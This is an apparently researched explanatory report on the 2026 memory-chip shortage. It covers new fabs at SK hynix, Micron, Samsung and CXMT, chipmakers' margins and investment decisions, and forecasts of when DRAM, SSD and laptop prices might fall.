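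Each new process now brings a smaller gain in memory per wafer than the one before, and a more complex process can take up more of the clean room. Suppose a factory makes 100 wafers a month with 1,000 gigabytes on each, then converts half its space to a process that fits 30% more memory on each wafer. Its output rises by 15%. If the new process also needs 10% more space per wafer, the converted half can make only about 45 wafers instead of 50, and output rises by 9%. These invented numbers illustrate why SK hynix's managers said in October that more investment and more factories would not automatically mean more supply.

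Converting a production line to another product is quicker than building a new one, but it reduces the supply of what the line made before. Micron said some manufacturers were converting clean-room space from NAND flash to DRAM. The benefit to laptop buyers is limited because laptop SSDs use NAND, so cheaper RAM would come with a more expensive SSD. Micron's Virginia factory also started making DDR4 on a newer process in 2026, but mainly for industrial customers, so owners of old PCs would benefit only indirectly.

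According to 董, some HBM customers were also planning to stretch the supply by using stacks of eight chips instead of twelve, so that the same number of chips would serve more AI processors. Shorter stacks should waste fewer chips, too. At the 98% survival rate per chip assumed earlier, 85% of eight-chip stacks would work, compared with 78% of twelve-chip stacks. SK hynix said larger chips in the next generation would make up for much of the lost capacity per stack, so the change may not free much silicon for phones and laptops.

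### The main projects

| Maker | Plant | Product | Next step, as of autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | M15X, Cheongju | mainly HBM | full capacity by the end of 2026 |
| SK hynix | Y1, Yongin | DRAM | first clean room, February 2027 |
| Micron | Tongluo, Taiwan | DRAM | meaningful shipments, mid-2027 |
| Micron | Idaho 1 | DRAM | first wafers, mid-2027 |
| Micron | Hiroshima, Japan | DRAM | first output, second half of 2028 |
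| Micron | Singapore | NAND flash | first output, second half of 2028 |
| Micron | Idaho 2 | DRAM | first wafers, late 2028 |
| SK hynix | M17, Cheongju | NAND flash | first clean room, December 2028 |
| SK hynix | Y2, Yongin | DRAM, including HBM | first clean room, June 2029 |
| Micron | New York 1 | DRAM | first wafers, 2030 |
| Samsung | P5, Pyeongtaek | DRAM | under construction, no opening date given |
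| Samsung | P5 Fab 2, Pyeongtaek | DRAM | in preparation, no opening date given |

Y1's clean room opens before Idaho 1 produces its first wafers, but Y1 will still need tools and testing, so the two could start supplying customers at about the same time. Neither is likely to ship much before the end of 2027. Micron's Hiroshima project may add less capacity than a new factory would, because the company said the project was meant to make room for future manufacturing processes.

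Samsung's new plants, P5 and P5 Fab 2, could add the most capacity. The South Korean magazine Sisa Journal, cited by TrendForce, reported that together they would have about as much capacity as Samsung's four existing factories in Pyeongtaek, and that P5 was six months ahead of schedule. Without an opening date, it is hard to tell when the chips will arrive.

Chipmakers also sped up several other projects. SK hynix moved up the opening of Y1's first clean room by three months. In September 2025 Micron expected the first wafers from Idaho 1 in the second half of 2027, and it now expects them in the middle of that year. Tongluo's schedule moved up by about one quarter. These companies had more money than ever and a strong incentive to sell more chips at 2026 prices, but they could speed up plants already under way by only a few months.

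Much of the new output already has buyers. SK hynix has long-term agreements with 14 large customers, including the big cloud providers, for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. Managers said its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029, but that includes quantities still under negotiation. A new plant that serves only data centres could still help phone and PC makers if it leads cloud providers to buy less from older plants.

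### Did the makers hold back?

The makers' profits explain why many people suspected they did. An operating margin is the share of revenue left after production costs and running costs such as research and salaries.

| Operating margin | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix, July to September | 15% in 2022, about 47% in 2025 | 80% |
| Micron, June to August | 32% in 2025 | 81% |
| Micron, full financial year | 26% in 2025 | 75% |

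SK hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62.8 billion) in the third quarter (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'* (박, 2026) gives Micron's margins. According to 鲍, Micron's phone and PC unit had a gross margin of 90%, and no other unit's was higher. The 88% that Tom's Hardware gave for consumer memory is therefore probably an operating margin.

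TechRadar argued that the big three had "no commercial incentive whatsoever to loosen supply". The companies' statements give that view some support. In July SK hynix (2026) promised to maintain "capital expenditure discipline", meaning it would not spend too freely on new capacity. In a bulletin of 19 August, TrendForce expected manufacturers to add production lines in phases and adjust output to demand, so as to "preserve healthy industry profitability".

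A large maker can have a reason to expand slowly even without an agreement between competitors. Suppose it sells 40 of the 100 units in a market at $10 each, earning $400. It then adds five units, and because buyers don't need much more when the price falls, the price drops 12% to $8.80. The maker now sells 45 units for $396, so its revenue has fallen even before it pays for the factory. A small competitor that goes from 10 units to 15, with the same drop in price, increases its revenue from $100 to $132.

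But if a competitor is going to expand anyway, the price falls whatever a large maker does, and a maker that holds back also loses customers. TechRadar's claim is therefore too strong. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron each stood to gain from having chips to sell when the others did not, and all three were building.

The argument for caution is based on what happened after earlier booms. In October 2022, as memory prices fell, SK hynix reported a 60% drop in quarterly operating profit from a year earlier. It decided to cut the following year's investment by more than half, according to Park's *'Earnings Shock' SK Hynix Q3 Operating Profit Down 60%*. ChatGPT appeared about a month later. If SK hynix had approved another factory that October and completed it as quickly as M15X, the factory would have reached full capacity around June 2025, just before the shortage.

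That cut looks like a mistake only in hindsight. A company deciding whether to build a factory has to guess memory prices three or more years ahead, and a factory that opens during a glut can lose money for a long time. Investors were wary even in March 2026. Micron said that month that its capital spending would exceed $25 billion in the financial year, above the $22.4 billion analysts had expected, and the news overshadowed a strong sales forecast, according to Bloomberg's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026).

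Micron's cash-flow figures imply that it invested about $27 billion in the 2026 financial year, after subsidies, nearly twice the $14 billion it had planned for the year before. Its revenue grew faster, to 3.6 times the earlier level, so investment fell from about 37% of revenue to 21%. The total is the better measure of effort, because higher memory prices raise Micron's revenue without making it any easier to build a clean room. The falling percentage does not by itself show that Micron is holding back.

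SK hynix also increased its planned spending for 2026 and expected to spend much more in 2027, S&P Global (2026) reported. The 54.3 trillion won it approved for Y2 and M17 in August equals about two months of operating profit at its third-quarter rate. It held 114.5 trillion won in cash at the end of September and planned to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for the year, so a lack of cash was not the reason it built slowly. The payout doesn't prove that SK hynix was rationing memory, since extra money could not have produced a clean room in 2026.

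The largest investment figures are the least informative, because the companies can slow down if demand weakens. In June, SK hynix announced a long-term plan worth 1,100 trillion won (Song, 2026). *Micron commits $250 billion to US chip buildout* (Chen, 2026) reports that Micron raised its planned American investment to more than $250 billion through 2035. Micron said in March that it would keep adjusting its supply plans to the market.

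The strongest evidence that the chipmakers could have built faster is how much they shortened their own long-range schedules. SK hynix had planned to finish its four Yongin factories by 2045 and now plans to finish them by 2033. Samsung had intended to build P5 and P5 Fab 2 one after the other but switched to building them at the same time after the government asked it to, according to Sisa Journal. Changes this large mean that construction limits can't have dictated the old schedules.

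SK hynix had completed 99% of the first phase of its power and water supply by August 2026, according to Edaily, but it won't start building Y2 until July 2027. The company may need the time for design and permits, or for builders to finish more of Y1 next door. An SK hynix official told The Investor only that the company had decided to invest "after a careful review of demand".

Fear of a glut is also becoming a weaker reason for chipmakers to hold back. Micron says the minimum prices in its largest long-term agreements would keep its gross margin well above the peak of any earlier boom. Fourteen of the agreements it had signed by June guaranteed about $100 billion in revenue even at those minimum prices. A company with that protection can take more risks with new factories than SK hynix could in 2022.

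Chipmakers' motives in the summer of 2026 had little effect on the shortage that August, because the chips on sale came from factories the companies had approved years earlier, and there is no sign that they were leaving DRAM lines idle. Their caution in 2022 and 2023 probably made the shortage worse, and their decisions in 2026 will affect how long it lasts.

### CXMT, the Chinese alternative

Like the small competitor in the example above, CXMT, the fourth-largest DRAM maker, has the most to gain from expanding. Its share of worldwide DRAM revenue nearly doubled in a year, to about 9% in the third quarter of 2026. The company listed its shares in Shanghai in late July and became mainland China's most valuable company on its first day of trading, as Barnes reported. That value reflects what investors expect CXMT to earn. Being listed also makes it easier for the company to raise money for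 factories, but they still take years to build.

CXMT's technology is behind that of the big three. James Zhao, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told AFP that the company "remains in a follower position" in the most advanced products. The gap matters most for HBM. Zhao thought the shortage could give CXMT an advantage in conventional DRAM, because customers who can't get enough from the leaders have a reason to try a newcomer.

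HP, Asus and Acer finished testing and approving CXMT's chips around the middle of 2026 and have already begun using small quantities in a few laptop models, according to a Nikkei Asia report that TechRadar summarised in August. None of those models is sold in the United States.

An executive at one PC company told Nikkei that "we dare not source too much from CXMT at this moment", because Samsung, SK hynix and Micron control more than 90% of the market. TrendForce's figures put their share slightly lower. A PC maker that upset one of the three could receive less memory during the worst shortage in years, though the remark is not evidence that any supplier had made a threat.

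PC makers probably kept CXMT chips out of American models because of the political risk. TechRadar concluded that fear of the big three mattered more than American politics. That fear may explain the small quantities, but it doesn't explain why the laptops were sold outside the United States, since Samsung would have as much reason to object to a CXMT chip in a laptop sold in Germany as in one sold in Texas.

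CXMT's chips also cost as much as Samsung's, and PC makers couldn't reserve any beyond the current quarter. CXMT was reportedly giving priority to the AI plans of Huawei, the Chinese technology company. In a shortage, a new supplier can charge the market price, so CXMT can lower laptop prices only by adding enough supply to bring that price down.

If CXMT makes 10% of the world's DRAM and increases its output by 40% in a year, world supply grows by 4%. If phones, PCs and other devices use about half of all DRAM and receive everything CXMT adds, their supply grows by 8%, or by 4% if Chinese data centres take half of the extra chips. Either increase would help but could not undo a fivefold price rise while data centres keep buying more.

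Buyers in countries where laptops with CXMT memory aren't sold would still benefit somewhat, because each CXMT chip that HP puts in a laptop for Europe or Asia leaves one more Samsung or Micron chip for a laptop sold elsewhere. PC makers have also finished the months of testing, so they can order more chips as soon as CXMT has more to sell. Makers of cheap phones could also benefit, because they need ordinary DRAM and have little chance of outbidding a cloud provider for it.

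## When prices might fall

RAM prices could start to fall well before June 2029, when two new SK hynix plants are due to open. Several other plants should begin shipping chips in 2027 and 2028, and prices also depend on demand. Cooper gave the June 2029 date in a mid-August 2026 Engadget article about when RAM would get cheaper, which drew on statements from SK hynix, Micron and the consulting firm Deloitte.

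SK hynix and Micron benefit when customers expect a long shortage, because those customers are more willing to sign multi-year contracts at high prices.

Two of Cooper's figures make the price rise look larger than it was. He wrote "500x", but his own figures show an increase of a few hundred per cent. A $100 memory kit that now costs $500 has risen by 400%. At 500 times the old price, it would cost $50,000. He also gave a price of $1,200 for 32 gigabytes of RAM, but that is probably for a 64-gigabyte kit. In July, Notebookcheck's *DRAM crisis* put a 32-gigabyte Crucial kit at $549, and in September Burke and colleagues found that 64-gigabyte kits cost $1,300 to $1,400 on average.

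### Slower rises, a plateau, a fall or a return

Forecasts that memory prices will "ease" or "stabilise" can mean four different things. Suppose a chip that cost $30 in early 2025 goes from $100 to $150 in one quarter and to $165 in the next. The increases have slowed from 50% to 10%, but buyers are paying more than ever. If the chip stays at $165, its price has stopped rising. If it drops to $130, its price has fallen, but it still costs over four times as much as in early 2025. To return to $30, the price would have to fall 82% from its peak.

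Memory makers mostly forecast how long the shortage will last, and prices can level off or fall before it ends. In July, SK hynix warned that 2027 would be the worst year (Tom's Guide, *SK Hynix warns 2027 will be 'worst year' for RAM prices*). By October, it expected demand to exceed supply until 2030 (TechRadar, *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix*). Samsung said in July that it expected the shortage to last through 2028 (TechRadar, *Samsung hints at RAM shortages continuing through 2028*), and repeated that in October.

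Intel's chief executive expected another two to three years of trouble, according to TechRadar's *Can the RAM crisis get any worse?*. Intel has less reason than the memory makers to exaggerate, because expensive memory reduces sales of the PCs that use its processors.

Research firms such as TrendForce, Counterpoint and IDC sell data to both chipmakers and their customers, so they have no obvious reason to favour high or low forecasts. すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026) describes two scenarios that TrendForce published on 27 November. 황 (2026), in *[아이포럼 2026]"2028년 메모리 공급 늘지만 빅테크 구매 여력 줄어* reports a forecast that Counterpoint's Kang Kyung-soo gave at a conference in Seoul on 22 October. The investment research firm Bernstein advises shareholders, who want to know when chipmakers' profits will peak. PC Gamer gives Bernstein's July estimates for SK hynix.

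| Forecaster (2026) | Prices stop rising | Prices fall | Prices return to the old level |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, main scenario, November | second half of 2027 | from the first quarter of 2028 | – |
| TrendForce, pessimistic scenario, November | – | from the fourth quarter of 2027 | – |
| Counterpoint, October and November | around mid-2027 | 2028, by 20–30% | – |
| Bernstein, July | – | 2028, by over half at SK hynix | no, still about double 2025 |
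| IDC, August | not before 2028 | – | – |

TrendForce's second scenario is pessimistic for chipmakers and their investors. For someone waiting to buy a laptop, it is the good one.

PC Gamer reports that Bernstein forecast a DRAM price of $1.05 per gigabyte in 2028. The unit must be gigabits, because the average price in the third quarter of 2026 was $1.90 per gigabit. Bernstein expected SK hynix's gross margin to be 86.4% even after the fall. The company's production costs would then be less than a seventh of its prices, so prices could fall much further without causing losses.

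None of these forecasters predicted a full return to early-2025 prices. Around the start of December, one analyst did raise the possibility of "pre-AI pricing", but TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028* warned readers not to expect too much.

### What memory might cost at the end of 2027

On 18 November, TrendForce presented quarterly forecasts for conventional DRAM in Seoul, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). The table shows how those forecasts would change the price of chips that cost $100 in the third quarter of 2026.

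| Quarter | Forecast rise | Price at the low end | Price at the midpoint | Price at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% | $110 | $113 | $115 |
| Q1 2027 | 5–10% | $116 | $121 | $127 |
| Q2 2027 | 3–8% | $119 | $128 | $137 |
| Q3 2027 | 0–5% | $119 | $131 | $143 |
| Q4 2027 | 0–5% | $119 | $134 | $151 |

DRAM would cost about a third more at the end of 2027 than when AFP visited Hong Kong's computer shops, based on the midpoints of the forecast ranges, and 19% more based on the low ends. If prices stop rising after the second quarter, which TrendForce suggested nine days later might happen, the midpoint increase would be 28%.

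Counterpoint expected smaller increases until the first quarter of 2027 and stable prices around mid-2027. If prices rose by TrendForce's midpoints until March and then stopped rising, DRAM would cost about 21% more than in the third quarter of 2026. The two firms therefore disagree about how high prices will go and when they will level off, but neither firm's main forecast is for cheaper DRAM in 2027.

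The price increase forecast for 2027 looks larger when measured by annual averages. TrendForce's forecast implies a 19% rise between the last quarter of 2026 and the last quarter of 2027. But the average price for 2027 would be about 45% above the average for 2026, because 2026 includes the winter and spring months when memory was still much cheaper. Notebookcheck reported Bernstein's forecast that memory prices would rise another 43% in 2027. If Bernstein was comparing annual averages, the two forecasts were almost the same.

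The same effect explains why TrendForce could cut its forecasts and still expect worldwide DRAM revenue to grow by 69% in 2027, to $1.15 trillion. A 45% higher average price and 20% more chips would together raise revenue by about 74%.

Even if conventional DRAM prices fell in 2028 by the 20% to 30% that Kang considered possible, they could still be roughly as high as in August 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, this memory cost 5.0 to 5.7 times as much as a year earlier. A further 34% rise would bring it to TrendForce's peak of 6.7 to 7.6 times the summer 2025 price, and a 20% to 30% fall from there would leave it at 4.7 to 6.1 times that price. Kang expected a lower peak, so his own forecast implies a somewhat lower price. Returning from TrendForce's peak to the summer 2025 price would take a fall of 85% to 87%.

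### Prices from September to early December

Prices of memory kits kept rising in the autumn. Burke and colleagues found that 32-gigabyte DDR5 kits cost 363% more in September 2026 than a year earlier, and DDR4 kits of the same size 294% more. SSD prices had risen less, by 137% for a common 2-terabyte type. At the end of November, a 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit in the United States cost about $675 on average and was still getting more expensive, according to *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026). That figure comes from a small website, but it fits the prices larger publications had reported earlier.

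Contract prices were also rising, though more slowly. In early October, Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reported that TrendForce forecast fourth-quarter increases of 10% to 15% for conventional DRAM and 15% to 20% for HBM.

Spot prices had stopped rising by 27 November. *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, 2026) reports that an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip cost an average of $42.71 that day, about 1% less than at the previous count, and a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $60.33, down 0.7%. The DDR4 chip had cost almost the same on 18 August, at $42.90.

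This looks like the pause of spring 2026, when spot prices held steady while contract prices caught up. DDR4 still cost 55% more on the spot market than in October's contracts, and DDR5 cost 26% more than in September's. With gaps that large, there was no sign of a glut.

Small buyers were also receiving fewer chips. In September, Han (2026) reported in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* that long-term agreements would worsen the imbalance in 2027, citing Gerry Chen, general manager of the module maker Team Group. At the end of October, Han (2026) reported in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that industry sources expected supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters. This forecast most likely refers to supply for module makers and other customers without long-term agreements, since it cannot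 refer to total production, which was growing by more than 20% a year.

Price rises can therefore slow even as some buyers find memory harder to get. A laptop company that can't sell its machines at a higher price stops bidding for memory, and the chipmaker sells to a data centre instead.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In April 2026, Tom's Guide's *'The squeeze is real'* advised readers to "hold until August 2026" before buying a PC. It gave several reasons why prices might fall. Some DDR5 kits had become 20% cheaper. Google had found a way to compress the working memory of AI models to a sixth of its size. OpenAI had scaled back its tentative orders for memory, American companies were due $130 billion in tariff refunds, and PC makers were testing Chinese chips.

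Buyers who followed the advice faced higher prices. A MacBook Pro cost $300 more in August than in April, and American computer prices overall rose by almost 4% in August alone. The Chinese chips did arrive, but in small quantities and at the same prices as Samsung's. Kit prices did fall in some places, but this misled people about the rest of the market. That spring, PC Gamer's *Trendforce says DDR5 RAM kit prices have fallen 'sharply'* noted that contract prices were holding steady.

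Carmen Li, whose company Silicon Data sells memory price indexes, told Tom's Guide that she did not expect consumer prices to fall soon. Her forecast was better than the buying advice that accompanied it. The article said only that the direction of prices would be clearer by August, not that they would fall.

Counterpoint's March forecast is harder to judge because it is unclear which year it meant. PC Gamer's *'There is no scenario where memory prices correct in the second half'* applies the quotation in its title to 2027, but also says the shortage is unlikely to end before the second half of that year. The forecast was right if Counterpoint meant the second half of 2026, but if it meant 2027, TrendForce has since published a scenario in which prices fall in the final quarter of that year.

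Other forecasters revised their predictions in opposite directions. In February, IDC expected memory prices to stabilise by mid-2027, but in August it expected them to keep rising until at least 2028. In July, TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) predicted that DRAM would stay scarce throughout 2027, with prices still rising. Four months later, TrendForce expected prices to level off in 2027 despite a continued shortage. *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026) contrasted this newer forecast with the chipmakers' own.

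Forecasts have tended to follow the latest news, becoming gloomier for buyers while prices were soaring and more hopeful once some customers began cutting orders. TrendForce's first forecast for early 2026 was far off, even though it covered only a single quarter. The firm's forecast to the end of 2027 covers five quarters, so the range of $119 to $151 is probably too narrow.

### Would an AI bubble have to burst?

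Many people who want cheaper memory are hoping that AI companies will run out of money. Some evidence suggests that these companies' spending is approaching a limit. Kang said that big technology companies' capital spending had risen from less than half of the cash their businesses generate to more than 80%, and to 96% at Microsoft. In August, TrendForce expected cloud providers' spending to grow by 50% in 2027. At that rate, a company that generates $100 and spends $80 would spend $120 and have to cover the extra $20 with higher income, savings or outside money.

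Smaller AI companies depend more on outside money. TrendForce listed a possible change in Nvidia's policy on financing "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in AI, as one reason for caution among memory buyers. The others were the American midterm elections, which could affect how quickly companies build data centres, and new American restrictions on Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips. According to 권, Elon Musk warned on 21 November that delays in starting up data centres could leave the AI industry needing hundreds of billions of dollars in extra working capital.

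Samsung executive Kim Yong-kwan told an investor conference in November that neoclouds made up only about 8% of the market, so financial trouble at some of them was unlikely to threaten the whole industry's growth. Samsung has an interest in reassuring investors, but events that autumn support his claim. When some Chinese cloud companies cut their orders for server DRAM, North American companies quickly bought the chips.

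Memory could become cheaper without a crash, because supply is growing by more than a fifth each year. Suppose the world produces 100 units of memory, of which data centres take 50 and everyone else shares the other 50. Production then grows to 122.

| Growth in data-centre purchases | Data centres | Everyone else | Change for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 | 42 | −16% |
| 40% | 70 | 52 | +4% |
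| 20% | 60 | 62 | +24% |
| 0% | 50 | 72 | +44% |

If data centres bought 20% more memory instead of 60% more, AI companies would still be expanding, but the supply left for phone and PC makers would grow by almost a quarter rather than shrink by a sixth. Kang expected big technology companies' capital spending to grow more slowly in 2027 and possibly hardly at all in 2028. He described the likely result as a return to normal, with memory going back to phones and cars, not a collapse in demand.

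A collapse in demand would bring prices down faster, but long-term agreements would make the fall uneven. Suppose a chipmaker has 100 units to sell and has promised 60 to customers who must pay for them. If total demand drops from 100 to 90, those customers still take their 60, and everyone else wants only 30 of the remaining 40. The chipmaker has to cut its price to sell the last ten, which benefits customers without agreements. Small laptop and phone makers, who suffered most from the shortage, could therefore get the largest price cuts. TechInsights thought long-term agreements might dampen price swings, which is more plausible for the memory they cover than for the rest.

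Customers in serious trouble might not pay for what they had promised to buy, and the fall in prices would then spread to contracts as well.

Bankers also expect the boom to continue for another year. In late November, Goldman Sachs sharply cut its share-price targets for Samsung and SK hynix but judged that 2027 might be the tightest year for DRAM supply in fifteen years, according to a headline on 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026). The lower targets are compatible with a tight 2027 because share prices depend on profits for many years after that.

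### Double orders, weak sales and new supply

Memory buyers can make demand look stronger than it is. In a shortage, a company that needs 100 chips and expects to receive two-thirds of its order will ask for 150. Once deliveries improve, it cancels the extra 50, and the chipmaker loses a third of that customer's orders even though the customer still needs 100 chips.

Stockpiling has a similar effect. Suppose a PC maker uses 10 units of memory a week and keeps four weeks' supply. In one quarter it builds its stock up to ten weeks' supply, so it buys 190 units instead of 130. If it runs the stock back down to four weeks' supply in the next quarter, it buys only 70. Its purchases fall by 63%, even though it uses the same amount of memory in both quarters.

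PC makers were probably adding to their stocks in late 2026. 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, reported TrendForce's finding that they kept buying memory eagerly because they expected it to be scarce in 2027, even though higher laptop prices were hurting sales. How much of the industry's demand came from stockpiling is unknown. TrendForce's pessimistic scenario assumes that companies throughout the supply chain reduce their stocks, neoclouds invest less, and the United States tightens its export rules.

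Weak sales of phones and laptops have so far done little to lower DRAM prices, because chipmakers can make server memory instead. TrendForce warned that this might shrink the supply of PC memory in 2027. PC memory could then keep getting more expensive even if the average DRAM price levels off.

Flash storage will probably get cheaper first. By late November, TrendForce expected contract prices for NAND flash to drop by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027, and prices for all types of flash to be falling from the second quarter. Chinese cloud companies had cut their orders for data-centre SSDs by more than North American companies had added. Phone and PC makers were also fitting less storage to keep prices down, and flash makers planned to increase output by 25% to 30%, according to *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* (권, 2026).

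The flash market also changed quickly. In early October TrendForce expected flash prices to rise by 15% to 20% in the fourth quarter, but by the end of November it had cut that forecast to 8% to 13%. It still expected flash revenue to grow by 29% in 2027, with output growing at about the same rate, so the average price for the year would be about as high as in 2026.

New DRAM factories are less likely to lower prices soon. Kyung-Hyeon Kye, a former head of Samsung's chip business, said in May that Chinese production could start to relieve the shortage by late 2027 (Outlook Respawn, *Chinese DRAM Expansion Could Lower Memory Prices by 2027*, 2026). TrendForce did not expect substantial new output until 2028.

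Existing factories could increase the supply of ordinary DRAM sooner if AI companies bought fewer processors, because chipmakers could then move wafers back from HBM. In June, IDC (2026) listed HBM allocation first among the signals it was watching.

### Why laptops and phones may get cheaper later than chips

Laptop makers will still have expensive memory in stock when chip prices start to fall. TrendForce expected high-cost parts to reach finished laptops in the last quarter of 2026, long after chip prices had jumped. HP's revenue per PC took about half a year to fully reflect the jump in contract prices. If contract prices begin falling in early 2028 and the delay is similar, laptops will get noticeably cheaper in the second half of that year.

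Laptop and smartphone prices could respond faster when memory prices fall than when they rise. HP bought memory early because it expected prices to rise, but no company wants to hold a large stock when prices are falling. A company with little stock could also buy cheaper chips and undercut its competitors.

Some makers will first use any savings on parts to restore their profits. TechInsights estimates that Apple's price rise did not cover $44 of the iPhone 18 Pro's extra cost, so the first $44 saved on parts would only return Apple's profit per phone to its earlier level. Makers are more likely to cut prices if they have unsold machines or if a competitor cuts first.

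Memory is also only part of a laptop's cost. In the earlier example of a $900 laptop whose price rose to $1,332, the DRAM and SSD cost $468. A 25% fall in memory prices would save $117. If the maker passed on all of it, the laptop would cost $1,215, which is 9% less than at the peak but still 35% more than the original price.

Long-term agreements could delay price cuts further. Apple and Samsung were close to a multi-year DRAM deal starting in 2027, according to a Korean newspaper report that EconoTimes summarised in November. Such a deal protects a phone maker from shortages, but if it sets a minimum price, the phone maker must keep paying that minimum even if the market price falls below it.

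RAM sticks could get cheaper before laptops do, and even before contract prices fall, as some sticks did in spring 2026. Chips make up most of a stick's cost, and a shop with slow sales can change its price overnight. A sustained fall in RAM kit prices in several countries would be an early sign of relief, but the spring dip shows that a few weeks of lower prices aren't enough evidence of it.
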